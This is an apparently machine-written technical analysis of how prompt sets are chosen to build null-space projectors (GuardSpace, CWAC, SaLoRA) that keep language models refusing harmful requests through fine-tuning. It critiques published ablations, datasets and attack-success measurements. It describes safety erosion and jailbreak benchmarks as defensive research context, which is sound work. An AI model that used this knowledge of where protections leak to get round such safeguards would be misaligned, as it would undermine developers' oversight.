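# Choosing prompt sets to estimate activation-based safety subspaces in language models

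## How recorded hidden states become a protected subspace

An activation-based safety subspace is a set of directions inside a language model that developers hold fixed during further training so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. To find these directions, a developer runs prompts through the model and records its hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing them. The developer then blocks any weight change that would alter the model's computation on those vectors. The protected directions therefore depend on the choice of prompts.

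A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. The vector it computes for one token at one layer is a hidden state, or activation. Here the term usually means the vector that enters a linear layer, which multiplies it by a weight matrix W. The developer records hidden states for a set of prompts, called the estimation set, which may include responses. The safety subspace is the span of the directions estimated from that set. The directions orthogonal to all the recorded states make up the null space, where the weights can still change.

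### Why refusals need protecting

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. Customers then fine-tune the models, training them further on a smaller dataset for their own tasks. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can make models refuse less often, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. They fine-tuned two chat models with one pass through Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, and then gave each model 330 harmful instructions. The share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst possible score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

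Newer models do no better. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer from 6.2% to 75.4%. When they picked the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the share rose less but still exceeded 52%.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several explanations from the literature: alignment that reaches only the first few output tokens, alignment that sits in sparse regions of the weights, an "elasticity" that pulls a model back towards its much larger pre-training data, and similarity between the fine-tuning data and the alignment data. Guo and colleagues place the fault in the last layers. In their fine-tuned model, the signal for refusal still rose through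 the middle and late layers on harmful prompts, but a signal for compliance overtook it. Copying the final-layer hidden state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held over compliance words. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the output is computed almost directly from the final hidden state. The survival of the refusal signal in earlier layers is stronger evidence. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the refusal-related directions themselves shift and weaken, but its training data were ten harmful examples rather than benign ones.

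A method that keeps hidden states fixed does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. If every layer's output on a harmful prompt stays the same, so do the refusal signal and its effect on the answer.

Much fine-tuning today uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes the weight matrix W, which has d_out rows and d_in columns, and trains two thin matrices B and A whose product is added to it:

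W* = W + BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, with r far smaller than d_in or d_out. LoRA slows the erosion of refusals, but in an experiment by Guo and colleagues the unsafe share still rose from 2.4% after 100 examples to 44.8% after 5,000. The low rank limits how many directions the update can have, but not which ones, so a projector is needed to restrict the directions themselves.

Two measures of safety erosion are common in this literature. The harmfulness score (HS) is the share of responses to malicious prompts that a moderation classifier flags as unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, as judged in each study. The percentages from Guo and colleagues above are ASRs, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA training of Llama-2-7B-Chat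 on clean GSM8K data (school mathematics problems) raised the HS from 4.4% to 8.8%. When harmful examples made up a tenth of the training data, the HS rose to 56%.

HS and ASR cannot be converted into each other. For the unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhang and colleagues report an HS of 15.15% and an ASR of 1.52% on one set of harmful prompts, and an HS of 0.66% and an ASR of 7.95% on another. Qi and colleagues also use the term "harmfulness score", but for an average rating between 1 and 5.

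### From prompts to a projector

The method called GuardSpace, from Zhang and colleagues, and the one called CWAC, from Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, build their projectors by the same recipe:

1. Run the estimation set through the aligned model before any fine-tuning, and record the vectors that enter each linear layer.
2. For each layer, stack these vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X with d_in rows.
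3. Form the second-moment matrix C = XXᵀ. This is a covariance matrix without the usual subtraction of the mean.
4. Compute the eigenvectors of C and keep those whose eigenvalues are zero or close to zero. Call the matrix of kept eigenvectors Q̂.
5. Build the projector P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ.
6. During fine-tuning, replace every weight update ΔW by ΔWP.

C earns its place by its size. X gains columns with every prompt, while C stays at d_in by d_in however large the estimation set grows. The substitution loses nothing, because a vector v is orthogonal to every recorded state exactly when Cv = 0. One direction is immediate: if Xᵀv = 0, then Cv = XXᵀv = 0. For the other, suppose Cv = 0. Then

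0 = vᵀCv = vᵀXXᵀv = ‖Xᵀv‖²

and a vector of length zero is zero, so Xᵀv = 0. (Peng and colleagues state the same theorem, but the last step of their written proof assumes that a positive semi-definite matrix sends no nonzero vector to zero, which is false in general. The line above repairs it.)

The guarantee now follows quickly. Take the case in which all the kept eigenvalues are exactly zero. Each column of Q̂ is orthogonal to every recorded state, so Q̂ᵀX = 0, and therefore PX = Q̂Q̂ᵀX = 0. The updated layer gives

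(W + ΔWP)X = WX + ΔW(PX) = WX.

The cancellation holds regardless of the size of ΔW or the data that produced it. Under LoRA, the update is BA, so the layer computes with W + BAP and the same cancellation applies.

An eigenvalue is exactly zero only if the recorded states have no component along its eigenvector, and once the recorded vectors outnumber the d_in coordinates there may be no such direction. Peng and colleagues therefore keep every eigenvector whose eigenvalue falls below a small threshold τ. For any recorded state x this gives ‖Px‖² ≤ τ, so the layer's output on x can move by at most ‖ΔW‖√τ. A higher threshold lets fine-tuning use more directions but preserves the outputs less strictly, and a long run that builds up a large ΔW will move them further.

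Where P is applied in the training loop also matters. Zhang and colleagues build P into the layer, so the effective update always has the form BAP. Peng and colleagues describe projecting the weight update, but their algorithm multiplies the gradient by the projector and then takes a step. The two are equivalent under plain gradient descent, but Peng and colleagues use AdamW, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the rescaled gradient may no longer cancel on X. For the update to cancel exactly, the projection has to come after the rescaling.

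### Why every changed weight needs the projector

The cancellation above concerns a single layer, and it assumes that the layer still receives X. Whether it does depends on everything beneath it.

Suppose that every weight matrix that fine-tuning changes has its own exact projector, and that the model is given a prompt from the estimation set. The vectors entering the first layer come from a fixed lookup table, so fine-tuning does not change them. If the vectors entering a layer are unchanged, its linear maps return their old outputs because of the cancellation. The layer's other operations (attention weighting, normalisation, nonlinear functions) have unchanged parameters and inputs, so their outputs are also unchanged, and so are the vectors entering the next layer. By induction, this holds for every layer, and the model assigns the same next-token probabilities as before fine-tuning.

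The developer can therefore compute X once, on the original model, and it stays correct throughout training. If the estimation set contains only bare prompts, the guarantee covers only the first token of the response, because each later token adds hidden states that the recorded X does not contain.

If one changed weight lacks a projector, the induction breaks there. The layers above receive X + ΔX in place of X, and a projected layer then returns

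(W + ΔWP)(X + ΔX) = WX + WΔX + ΔWPΔX.

The term WΔX, the drift in a layer's output due to changed inputs, remains even if the layer's own weights don't change. Peng and colleagues separate it from the drift due to changed weights, which is the only part the projector removes. This matters for their own method, which trains all the weights but applies the projector to only one matrix per layer, the feed-forward block's output matrix. To limit the remaining drift, they add a penalty on changes in selected internal features.

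Their ablation gives some idea of how much partial projection helps. On Llama-2-7B trained on GSM8K, ordinary fine-tuning left an HS of 50.12%, projection alone brought it to 18.55%, and projection with the penalty brought it to 12.38%. On Mistral-7B, projection alone did better than the combination, with 19.87% against 25.12%. Projecting one matrix per layer therefore helped a great deal in both models, but the value of the added penalty is less certain. LoRA makes full coverage easier, since only the adapter weights change and each adapter can have its own P.

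Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, object to null-space defences in general. They argue that the first steps of benign fine-tuning may avoid the weight directions on which safety depends, but the curvature of the training loss bends later steps into them, so a constraint computed at the start works only for the early steps. Their safety directions lie in the space of all the model's weights and come from a local approximation around the original model. By contrast, the hidden-state condition is linear, so any sum of updates satisfying ΔWX = 0 also satisfies it, and the induction shows that X remains valid as training proceeds. The objection therefore does not apply to sampled prompts under full projection. It still applies to every other prompt, because there the constraint leaves part of the update free to grow.

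### What the constraint covers

How much is left free for a new prompt is easy to write down. Let x be its hidden state at some layer. The projected update changes the layer's output by ΔWPx, so only the part of x outside the safety subspace can have any effect. The share of x that lies there is its leakage, a term coined for present purposes:

leakage(x) = ‖Px‖² / ‖x‖²

A leakage of 0 means that x lies in the span of the recorded states and the update cannot affect it, while a leakage of 1 means that x is orthogonal to all of them and has no protection. Values in between give an upper bound on the change but do not predict it, because fine-tuning may leave the exposed directions alone or change them in a way that has no bearing on refusal. The estimation set therefore protects the span of its hidden states. A harmful request that differs from every sampled prompt in wording or topic is still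 protected if its hidden states are linear combinations of the recorded ones, and a request that looks similar to a sampled prompt can be unprotected if its hidden states are not.

The span also contains states unrelated to harm, because harmless prompts share features such as grammar, chat formatting and common words with harmful ones. Wherever the hidden states of harmless prompts fall inside the span, fine-tuning cannot change how the layer treats them, which limits what a customer can teach the model.

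X records the inputs to each layer, and the constraint preserves the layer's response to them, whether the model refused the sampled request or complied. Peng and colleagues guard against preserving unsafe compliance by recording hidden states where the base model "correctly refuses". This precaution is worthwhile because Zhang and colleagues measured an HS of 10.4% for Mistral-7B-Instruct before any fine-tuning. If an estimation set of 520 prompts drew unsafe answers at that rate, the constraint would preserve the wrong behaviour on about 54 of them.

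The same reasoning limits what one can credit to the projector. Zhang and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B-Chat's average HS fell from 4.4% to 2.7% during fine-tuning, and they attribute the drop to the projector. But on sampled prompts the constraint prevents improvement as well as decline, so any real gain must come from prompts outside the sample, where weight updates could still change the model's behavior.

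### A three-dimensional example

Let a layer take inputs with three coordinates, and let the estimation set yield two harmful hidden states, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0). One can read the first coordinate as something all prompts share and the second as something specific to harm. Then

C = XXᵀ =
| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 9 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Its eigenvalues are about 22.6, 0.4 and 0. The eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the third axis, so P keeps a vector's third coordinate and sets the other two to zero.

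Suppose fine-tuning would add the row (5, −4, 2) to the weights. Without projection, this would shift the output on the hidden state (3, 1, 0) by 15 − 4 = 11. Projection changes the row to (0, 0, 2), which leaves the output unchanged on both (3, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 0).

Suppose the harmful state (3, 1, 1) was not sampled. Its projection is (0, 0, 1), so its leakage is 1/(9 + 1 + 1) = 1/11, or about 9%. The projected update still shifts its output by 2. Whether the model still refuses depends on how the rest of the network processes that shift.

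A harmless state (3, 0, 0), by contrast, lies in the span because it equals twice (3, 1, 0) minus (3, 2, 0). The layer's response to it therefore cannot change, even though the estimation set contained no harmless prompts. The difference in means, which is the average harmful state minus the average harmless one, would be (0, 1.5, 0) and would leave out the shared first axis.

Setting the threshold τ to 0.5 adds the middle eigenvalue's eigenvector, roughly (0.46, −0.89, 0), to the free directions. This gives fine-tuning a second direction, but the two sampled states, which were fully protected before, now have leakages of about 2.3% and 1.3%.

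### Where the technique comes from

The idea belongs to continual learning, the study of how to train a network on one task after another without losing the earlier ones. Gradient projection memory (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) stores the main directions that activations occupied on earlier tasks and takes new gradient steps orthogonal to them. In the same year, Wang and colleagues used the null space of the uncentred covariance of layer inputs, which is the matrix C above. AlphaEdit (Fang and colleagues, 2025), a method for changing individual facts in a language model, projects each edit so that it leaves other stored knowledge alone. Zhang and colleagues cite these last two works for their null-space condition. In the safety version, refusing harmful requests corresponds to the old task. The analogy is imperfect because a continual learner has had the data for its old task, whereas nobody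 has the full range of harmful requests and a sample has to be used instead.

### The prompt collections

The samples, and the tests of whether they worked, come mostly from a handful of public datasets.

| Dataset | Contents |
|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 short, blunt harmful instructions |
| HarmBench | Harmful behaviours for standardised automated attacks on models |
| JailbreakBench | Misuse requests, with matched harmless ones, for testing jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a refusal) |
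| BeaverTails | Questions and answers in 14 harm categories, with human safety labels |
| SORRY-Bench | Unsafe requests across many topics, for testing refusal |
| HEx-PHI | The benchmark of Qi and colleagues: 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories |
| ToxiGen | Machine-generated toxic and neutral statements about social groups |
| OR-Bench | Harmless prompts that look harmful, for testing excessive refusal, plus a smaller toxic set |
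| Alpaca | About 52,000 demonstrations of following ordinary instructions |

Zhang and colleagues say the 520 prompts used for their main projector came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that may lead a model into toxic text. But their link for that dataset goes to SORRY-Bench, which contains requests that a model can refuse.

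## Harmful requests as the source of hidden states

For a developer who wants to preserve refusals, the obvious source of hidden states is requests that the model is supposed to refuse. GuardSpace and CWAC both start with such requests, and experiments with both methods show that a projector made from harmful prompts can keep most refusals intact through fine-tuning. Neither paper directly tested whether the prompts need to be harmful for this to work.

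### How GuardSpace uses its prompts

Zhang and colleagues record a hidden state at every token of each harmful prompt, so X has B × L columns for B prompts of L tokens each. Many of these columns are unrelated to harm. The models compute each hidden state from the current token and the ones before it, so a request for a tutorial on how to make a bomb has the same hidden states before the word "bomb" as an otherwise identical request about a cake has before "cake".

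GuardSpace uses two estimation sets. One consists of 520 AdvBench prompts and determines the starting values of the LoRA adapters. The other consists of 520 prompts that Zhang and colleagues attribute to RealToxicityPrompts, and it supplies the projector P. (Their description of the method has a single set of prompts doing both jobs, but their experiments use two.)

The starting values need some explanation. Ordinary LoRA begins with BA = 0, whereas GuardSpace begins with a piece of the original weight matrix. Zhang and colleagues multiply W by the second-moment matrix C, which magnifies the input directions that harmful prompts use most. They then apply a singular value decomposition, which writes the product as a sum of simple components ranked by size. The 128 smallest components, multiplied by C⁻¹ to undo the magnification, become the starting values of B and A. The larger components,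 which Zhang and colleagues regard as relevant to safety, stay frozen. To leave the model's behaviour unchanged at the start, they subtract the adapters' initial contribution from the frozen weights:

W′ = W − BAP, so that W′ + BAP = W.

The starting values require C⁻¹, which exists only if C has no zero eigenvalues, but the projector consists of eigenvectors of C whose eigenvalues are zero. For the starting values, Zhang and colleagues add positive numbers to the diagonal of C until they can invert it accurately. For the projector, they say they keep the eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues, but their diagram marks these eigenvalues as approximately zero, and they give no cut-off.

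The cut-off could matter a lot. Most linear layers in Llama-2-7B take inputs with 4,096 coordinates, and 520 prompts of eight tokens each already yield 4,160 vectors. If these vectors spanned the whole space, the exact null space would contain only the zero vector, P would be zero and the adapters could not change the layer. The model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 13.0% to 28.0%, so P was not zero everywhere. Either the recorded vectors overlap too much to span the space in some layers, or the cut-off is above zero and even the sampled prompts have only approximate protection.

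### What the projector contributes

In their main ablation, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 900 GSM8K problems and 100 harmful examples. The HS on BeaverTails prompts was 3.6% with the full method and 52.0% when they removed the projector but kept the special starting values.

They repeated the ablation with Mistral-7B-Instruct and with AG News, a task in which the model sorts news articles by topic. The table gives the HS in per cent.

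| Model and task | Plain LoRA | Starting values only | Projector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 56.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AG News | 17.6 | 58.8 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 60.0 | 61.6 | 14.8 | 12.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, AG News | 54.8 | 57.6 | 16.4 | 11.6 |

Nearly all of the protection comes from the projector. The starting values alone made little difference in three of the settings, and they more than tripled the HS for Llama-2-7B-Chat on AG News, although Zhang and colleagues describe the trained components as irrelevant to safety. Adapter size may be part of the reason. The plain LoRA adapters have rank 8 and sit on two attention matrices per layer, while the GuardSpace adapters have rank 128, so the fairest test of the projector compares "starting values only" with "both". In that comparison, the projector lowered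 the HS by 46 to 56 points. It also lowered task accuracy every time, by 0.6 points for Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, just under 2 points for Mistral on each task, and 6.1 points for Llama-2-7B-Chat on AG News.

An effect of this size is too large to be sampling error. Nearly every HS that Zhang and colleagues report is a multiple of 0.4%, as it would be with a test set of 250 prompts. If that was the size of the test set, 3.6% means 9 unsafe answers and 52.0% means 130. Differences of one or two points could be sampling error, since the usual 95% interval around 9 out of 250 runs from about 2% to 7%.

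Small differences in HS are weak evidence, because even the score reported for the unmodified model changed between versions of the paper. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat an HS of 4.4% before fine-tuning in the conference paper and 2.4% in an earlier version, although the scores for the fine-tuned models were the same in both. GuardSpace's 3.6% on GSM8K is therefore better than the original model's score in the conference paper but slightly worse than its score in the earlier version.

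In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of components used as starting values. The HS stayed low between 128 and 512 but rose sharply at 1,024. They suggest that using this many components begins to remove weights that safety depends on. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their own construction, because W′ + BAP equals W at the start for any number of components, so no weights have been removed. If they kept the projector in place, it also cancels any update on the sampled prompts, however large the adapter is. The rise must then come from states with some leakage. These could belong to test prompts outside the estimation set, or to the sampled prompts themselves if the cut-off was above zero. A larger adapter gives fine-tuning more ways to change the outputs for these states.

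### Four corpora, two of them uncertain

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the choice of harmful prompts matters by repeating the GSM8K experiment with projectors built from four prompt sets: AdvBench, OR-Bench, RealToxicityPrompts and an equal mix of the three. Each set had 520 prompts. They compared the results with AsFT, a rival defence that penalises weight updates that depart from the direction in which alignment training moved the model. AsFT had an HS of 14.4% and an accuracy of 26.0%.

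All four projectors beat AsFT on both measures. The AdvBench projector gave the highest accuracy and the RealToxicityPrompts projector gave the lowest HS, but Zhang and colleagues describe the variation between corpora as mild. They plot the results without printing the numbers, so exact values are available only for RealToxicityPrompts, the default source in their main experiment, where the HS was 3.6% and the accuracy 28.0%. If the test set has 250 prompts, a difference of two points in HS is only five answers, so the order of the corpora might change in a repeat of the experiment.

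Agreement between different corpora would still be useful evidence that the exact choice of harmful prompts matters little. But the contents of two of the three underlying corpora are unclear.

The first problem is the mismatch, noted earlier, between the name RealToxicityPrompts and the link to SORRY-Bench. The earlier version of the paper has the same link, and Zhang and colleagues also cite the SORRY-Bench paper ("Xie et al., 2024") as the source. Neither version's reference list includes the paper that introduced RealToxicityPrompts. However, the ethics statement in the conference paper lists RealToxicityPrompts among the datasets used and omits SORRY-Bench. SORRY-Bench seems the more likely source, because both the citation and the link point to it and because Zhang and colleagues describe their prompts as triggering the model's safety mechanism. Only their code or a correction could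 confirm which dataset they used.

The interpretation of the experiment depends on which dataset the prompts came from. If they came from SORRY-Bench, unsafe requests on many topics produced the lowest HS, which would favour broad coverage of harmful requests. If they came from RealToxicityPrompts, sentence openings produced the lowest HS. Most of these contain no request for the model to refuse, so the estimation set would not need to contain requests at all.

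OR-Bench raises a similar difficulty, because most of its prompts are harmless and Zhang and colleagues don't say which part they sampled. If they sampled the harmless part, their comparison already includes a projector made from harmless prompts, and that projector beat AsFT. They more likely sampled the toxic part, because they call all of their sources harmful. Also, when they used OR-Bench as a test set, the model trained with plain LoRA gave unsafe answers to 77.1% of the prompts, which would be unlikely if the prompts were harmless. But they could have drawn the projector's prompts from a different part of the benchmark than the test prompts.

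### Recording only the requests that the model refuses

In CWAC, Peng and colleagues keep only the harmful prompts that the original model refuses. GuardSpace has no such filter. It also records a column for every token, whereas in the notation of Peng and colleagues each prompt contributes a single column to X. Peng and colleagues don't say which token's state they use.

They project only the feed-forward block's output matrix because everything the block computes passes through it before reaching the rest of the model. They consider it the most direct point at which to hold the block's contribution steady. They also wanted a large space to work in. In Llama-2-7B, the input to this matrix has 11,008 coordinates. If each prompt adds one column, an estimation set of 2,460 prompts can fix at most 2,460 directions, which leaves more than three-quarters of the space free. An exact null space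 is then guaranteed to exist, which is not guaranteed for GuardSpace.

The filter removes requests that the model failed to refuse, so fine-tuning can still change directions found only in those requests. This could further weaken the model's safety where it is already weakest. Peng and colleagues don't report how many prompts the filter removed or what happens without it, so there is no measurement of whether it helps.

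Their account of the prompts is also inconsistent. The main text describes a pool with all of JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, plus 1,400 samples from BeaverTails. The appendix lists 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, 100 from HarmBench, 983 from AdvBench and 1,177 from BeaverTails, or 2,460 in total. But AdvBench has only 520 harmful instructions, and half of JailbreakBench's 200 prompts are harmless counterparts to the harmful ones.

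A more serious problem is that Peng and colleagues never say which prompts they used to build the projector. They introduce the pool as evaluation data, but they also take harmful training examples from it to test the method on poisoned datasets. They say they measure HS on unseen malicious prompts, but they describe no split between the prompts used for the projector and those used for the test. If the two overlap, part of the measured protection comes from the method's guarantee for the prompts used to build the projector, which does not cover new prompts.

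CWAC penalizes changes in internal features, which it identifies using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses each hidden state as a small number of active features. Peng and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the model refused. The pool's 2,460 prompts would have to average more than 28,000 tokens each to supply those 70 million tokens, so Peng and colleagues must have used other prompts or repeated the same ones many times.

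### What CWAC achieved

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned four models on three harmless tasks: GSM8K, AG News and SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive). CWAC reduced the average HS across these tasks from 52.45% to 10.81% for Llama-2-7B, from 66.03% to 9.77% for Llama-3-8B, from 64.45% to 24.22% for Mistral-7B and from 42.23% to 10.05% for Gemma-2-9B.

These figures don't separate the projector from the penalty. The ablation cited earlier for GSM8K does. Averaged over all three tasks, it gives the following HS, in per cent:

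| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Projector only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.15 | 14.49 | 19.57 | 12.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.24 | 17.11 | 19.02 | 10.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.78 | 19.25 | 31.89 | 23.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.74 | 17.01 | 19.97 | 10.07 |

(Peng and colleagues print 17.82 for the projector alone on Llama-2-7B, but their scores for the three tasks average 14.49.)

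The projector alone lowered the HS by 31 to 46 points, which strongly supports the basic approach. It also had a lower HS than the combination in five of the twelve pairings of model and task, including all three for Mistral-7B, although Peng and colleagues write that the combination has the lowest HS for every model.

Variation between runs may explain some of this. For ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3-8B on AG News, Peng and colleagues report an HS of 65.47% in the main experiment and 44.25% in the ablation, a gap of 21 points. The difference between the projector alone and the full method is smaller than this gap for every model, while the difference between the projector and no projector is larger.

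The reported scores for CWAC and GuardSpace are not a sound basis for ranking them, because the experiments differ. Zhang and colleagues train LoRA adapters on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful by default. Peng and colleagues train all the weights on 5,000 examples, with no harmful ones by default. Results differed widely even when both groups fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2-7B on clean GSM8K data. Without any defence, Zhang and colleagues report an HS of 8.8% and an accuracy of 24.6%, while Peng and colleagues report 52.17% and 70.81%. With the AsFT defence, the HS was 2.4% in the first paper and 20.31% in the second. Since the same defence gave results that differed by a factor of about eight, the gap between GuardSpace and CWAC could come entirely from the experimental set-up.

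These results also come from the methods' designers. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) independently tested a related method, SaLoRA, which projects the adapters' changes away from the model's original safety features. They used 64 safety samples and fine-tuned on a dataset in which 5% of the examples were unsafe. SaLoRA reduced the ASR of Llama-3.2-3B from 60.58% to 40.58%, but raised that of Gemma-3-4B from 48.85% to 54.62%. Zhang and colleagues left SaLoRA out of their comparison because it did worse than every other baseline when they ran it. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran SaLoRA with default settings as a competitor to their own method, and GuardSpace has a different design and a larger estimation set, so these findings are not direct evidence against GuardSpace. They do suggest that developers should wait for independent tests before relying on the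 published scores.

### Whether the prompts have to be harmful

Comparing results with and without a projector can show that the projector works, but not whether it works because the prompts used to estimate it were harmful. Testing that requires replacing it with a different projector.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten epochs (passes through the training data) with the harmful-prompt projector P, with a random projector, and with no projector, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI. With P, the ASR stayed close to zero. With no projector, it remained low for the first six or seven epochs and then rose above 20%. With the random projector, it was close to 100% throughout. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from the specific structure of P and not from a general restriction on training.

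The result is odder than Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A true projector only removes directions from the update, so an adapter without one can do everything that an adapter with a random projector can. Yet the restricted model lost its refusals at once, while the unrestricted one kept them for several epochs. Perhaps the random matrix was not a true projector and enlarged the updates. Or it may have damaged the model so badly that the model produced nonsense, which some ways of computing the ASR would count as a failure to refuse. The paper doesn't describe how the matrix was generated or how success was judged, so readers can't tell whether either explanation is correct.

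Even a well-behaved random projector would be a weak control. If it keeps k randomly chosen directions out of d, the expected leakage of any hidden state x is

E[‖Px‖²] / ‖x‖² = k/d.

A projector that isn't fitted to real hidden states exposes harmful and harmless states to the same degree. The harmful-prompt projector has a leakage near zero on the states it was fitted to. Comparing the two shows the benefit of fitting the projector to real hidden states, but not the benefit of using harmful prompts, because any set of prompts, such as a list of recipes, would also supply real hidden states.

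The more telling control is a projector made from equally many harmless prompts, with the same number of recorded tokens, the same number of free directions and the same fine-tuning data. If the HS stayed near 3.6%, the protection would come from features that all prompts share. If the HS rose back towards 52%, the protection would require harmful content. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues report such a test. It would take little compute, since the preparatory computation for GuardSpace on Llama-2-7B-Chat takes about 17 minutes on one GPU.

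The three-dimensional example from earlier shows why the outcome is hard to predict. If the estimation set contains only the harmless state (3, 0, 0), the projector sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the other two. The harmful state (3, 1, 0) then has a leakage of 1/10, so the harmless prompt protects 90% of its squared length. The unprojected update (5, −4, 2) would have shifted the layer's output on this state by 11, and the projected update (0, −4, 2) shifts it by −4. The projection makes the shift smaller, but the remaining shift comes entirely from the second coordinate, which is specific to harm. Whether a model would still refuse depends on whether fine-tuning erodes refusals mainly through the shared features or through the specific ones.

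One result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the shared part is large. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SST-2 and then tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The original model answered 46.07% correctly, the model trained with plain LoRA 42.50% and the GuardSpace model 45.79%. GuardSpace was built on harmful prompts, yet it preserved almost all of the original performance on questions that give the model no reason to refuse. The simplest explanation is that the span of the harmful prompts includes much of what the model uses for ordinary questions. The starting values may also have contributed, since Zhang and colleagues did not run this test with the projector alone. The result also does not replace the missing control, which would test how well harmless prompts preserve the model's behaviour on harmful ones.

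The GuardSpace evaluation came close to a more direct test of whether the projector singles out harmful requests. It compared the model's internal representations of 180 harmful prompts from BeaverTails before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K. The average distance was 9.71 with plain LoRA and 1.74 with GuardSpace, so the representations moved much less with GuardSpace, as its construction predicts. But the evaluation did not include the same measurement on harmless prompts. Much larger movement on those would mean that the projector does single out harmful requests, while equally small movement would mean that it limits changes to representations of text in general.

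## Refusal completions as the source of hidden states

GuardSpace and CWAC build their projectors from requests, though CWAC first drops any that the model fails to refuse. A developer can also record hidden states from refusal completions, the responses in which the model declines requests. These states reflect the act of declining, whereas states recorded from requests reflect what the user asked for. SaLoRA, a forerunner of GuardSpace, uses refusal completions but does not test whether they work better than requests alone, so the argument for them is mostly algebraic.

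### What the refusal adds to the request

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. It computes the probabilities for the first token from its hidden states at the end of the prompt, those for the second token from its states at the first, and so on. The probability of a whole refusal y₁, …, yₙ after a prompt x is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

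When every changed weight matrix has an exact projector, recording only the prompt's hidden states preserves the first factor, the probability of the refusal's first token. Including the refusal's hidden states in X as well preserves every factor, so the model is exactly as likely to give this refusal after fine-tuning as before. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token, a model that gave this refusal before fine-tuning will give it again word for word.

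This guarantee fails if the developer records hidden states at the refusal's tokens but not at the prompt's. First, the model selects its first word at the last token of the prompt, so the choice between "I cannot" and "Sure" comes before the first recorded state. Second, the refusal's tokens attend to the request's tokens. When X omits the request's states, their leakage is not constrained to be zero, so fine-tuning can change what the refusal's tokens receive from them through attention. The refusal's own states then drift from the recorded ones in later layers.

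Refusals also share wording. The vectors entering the first layer come from a lookup table, so if 420 refusals open with the same five tokens, those tokens add at most five directions there. In higher layers, attention mixes in the request, so the hidden state at the same word differs from one refusal to the next.

### Recording only the response

In an early experiment with recorded refusals, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to find which weights a model's refusals depend on. Their paper, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, set aside 100 of AdvBench's 520 requests for evaluation, gave the other 420 to Llama-2-7B-chat and collected answers in which it declined. One dataset made from these answers pairs each request with the full refusal, and a second pairs it with only the judgement segment, an opening such as "I am sorry". The second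 was included because earlier research had found that such openings strongly influence the rest of an answer.

Each dataset has 7,220 pairs, or about 17 per request, so the model must have answered many requests repeatedly. The pairs average 176 tokens with the full refusal and 49 with the judgement segment. Wei and colleagues sampled 128 pairs for each calculation.

Two of their methods work on recorded hidden states. Both discard the states at the prompt's tokens, because Wei and colleagues only wanted to measure what contributes to the response. The first method, Wanda, gives each weight a score:

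score(Wᵢⱼ) = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Xⱼ is row j of X, so a weight scores highly if it is large and acts on an input coordinate that is active during refusals. The second method, ActSVD, selects directions instead of single weights. It applies a singular value decomposition to WX and keeps the directions in which the layer's output on the refusal tokens is largest. A third method, SNIP, estimates how much the probability of the response would change if a weight were set to zero.

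Wei and colleagues compared the two datasets by checking how strongly the model's behaviour depended on the weights that each one identified. The results were very similar for weights that matter to safety but not to general ability, and they conclude that the judgement segment is as effective as the full refusal for finding these weights. However, the weights that scored lowest on the short dataset affected the success of two kinds of attack more than those that scored lowest on the full dataset. One possible reason is that a full refusal contains a lot of ordinary prose, which would raise the scores of weights that have little to do with declining, but the paper does not test this.

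Neither finding applies directly to a safety subspace. The comparison covers individual weights, not the directions from ActSVD. The search for safety-specific weights also used SNIP, which depends on the response's probability as well as on recorded states. Two datasets can also produce similar overall results from different weights, and Wei and colleagues don't report how much the two selections overlap.

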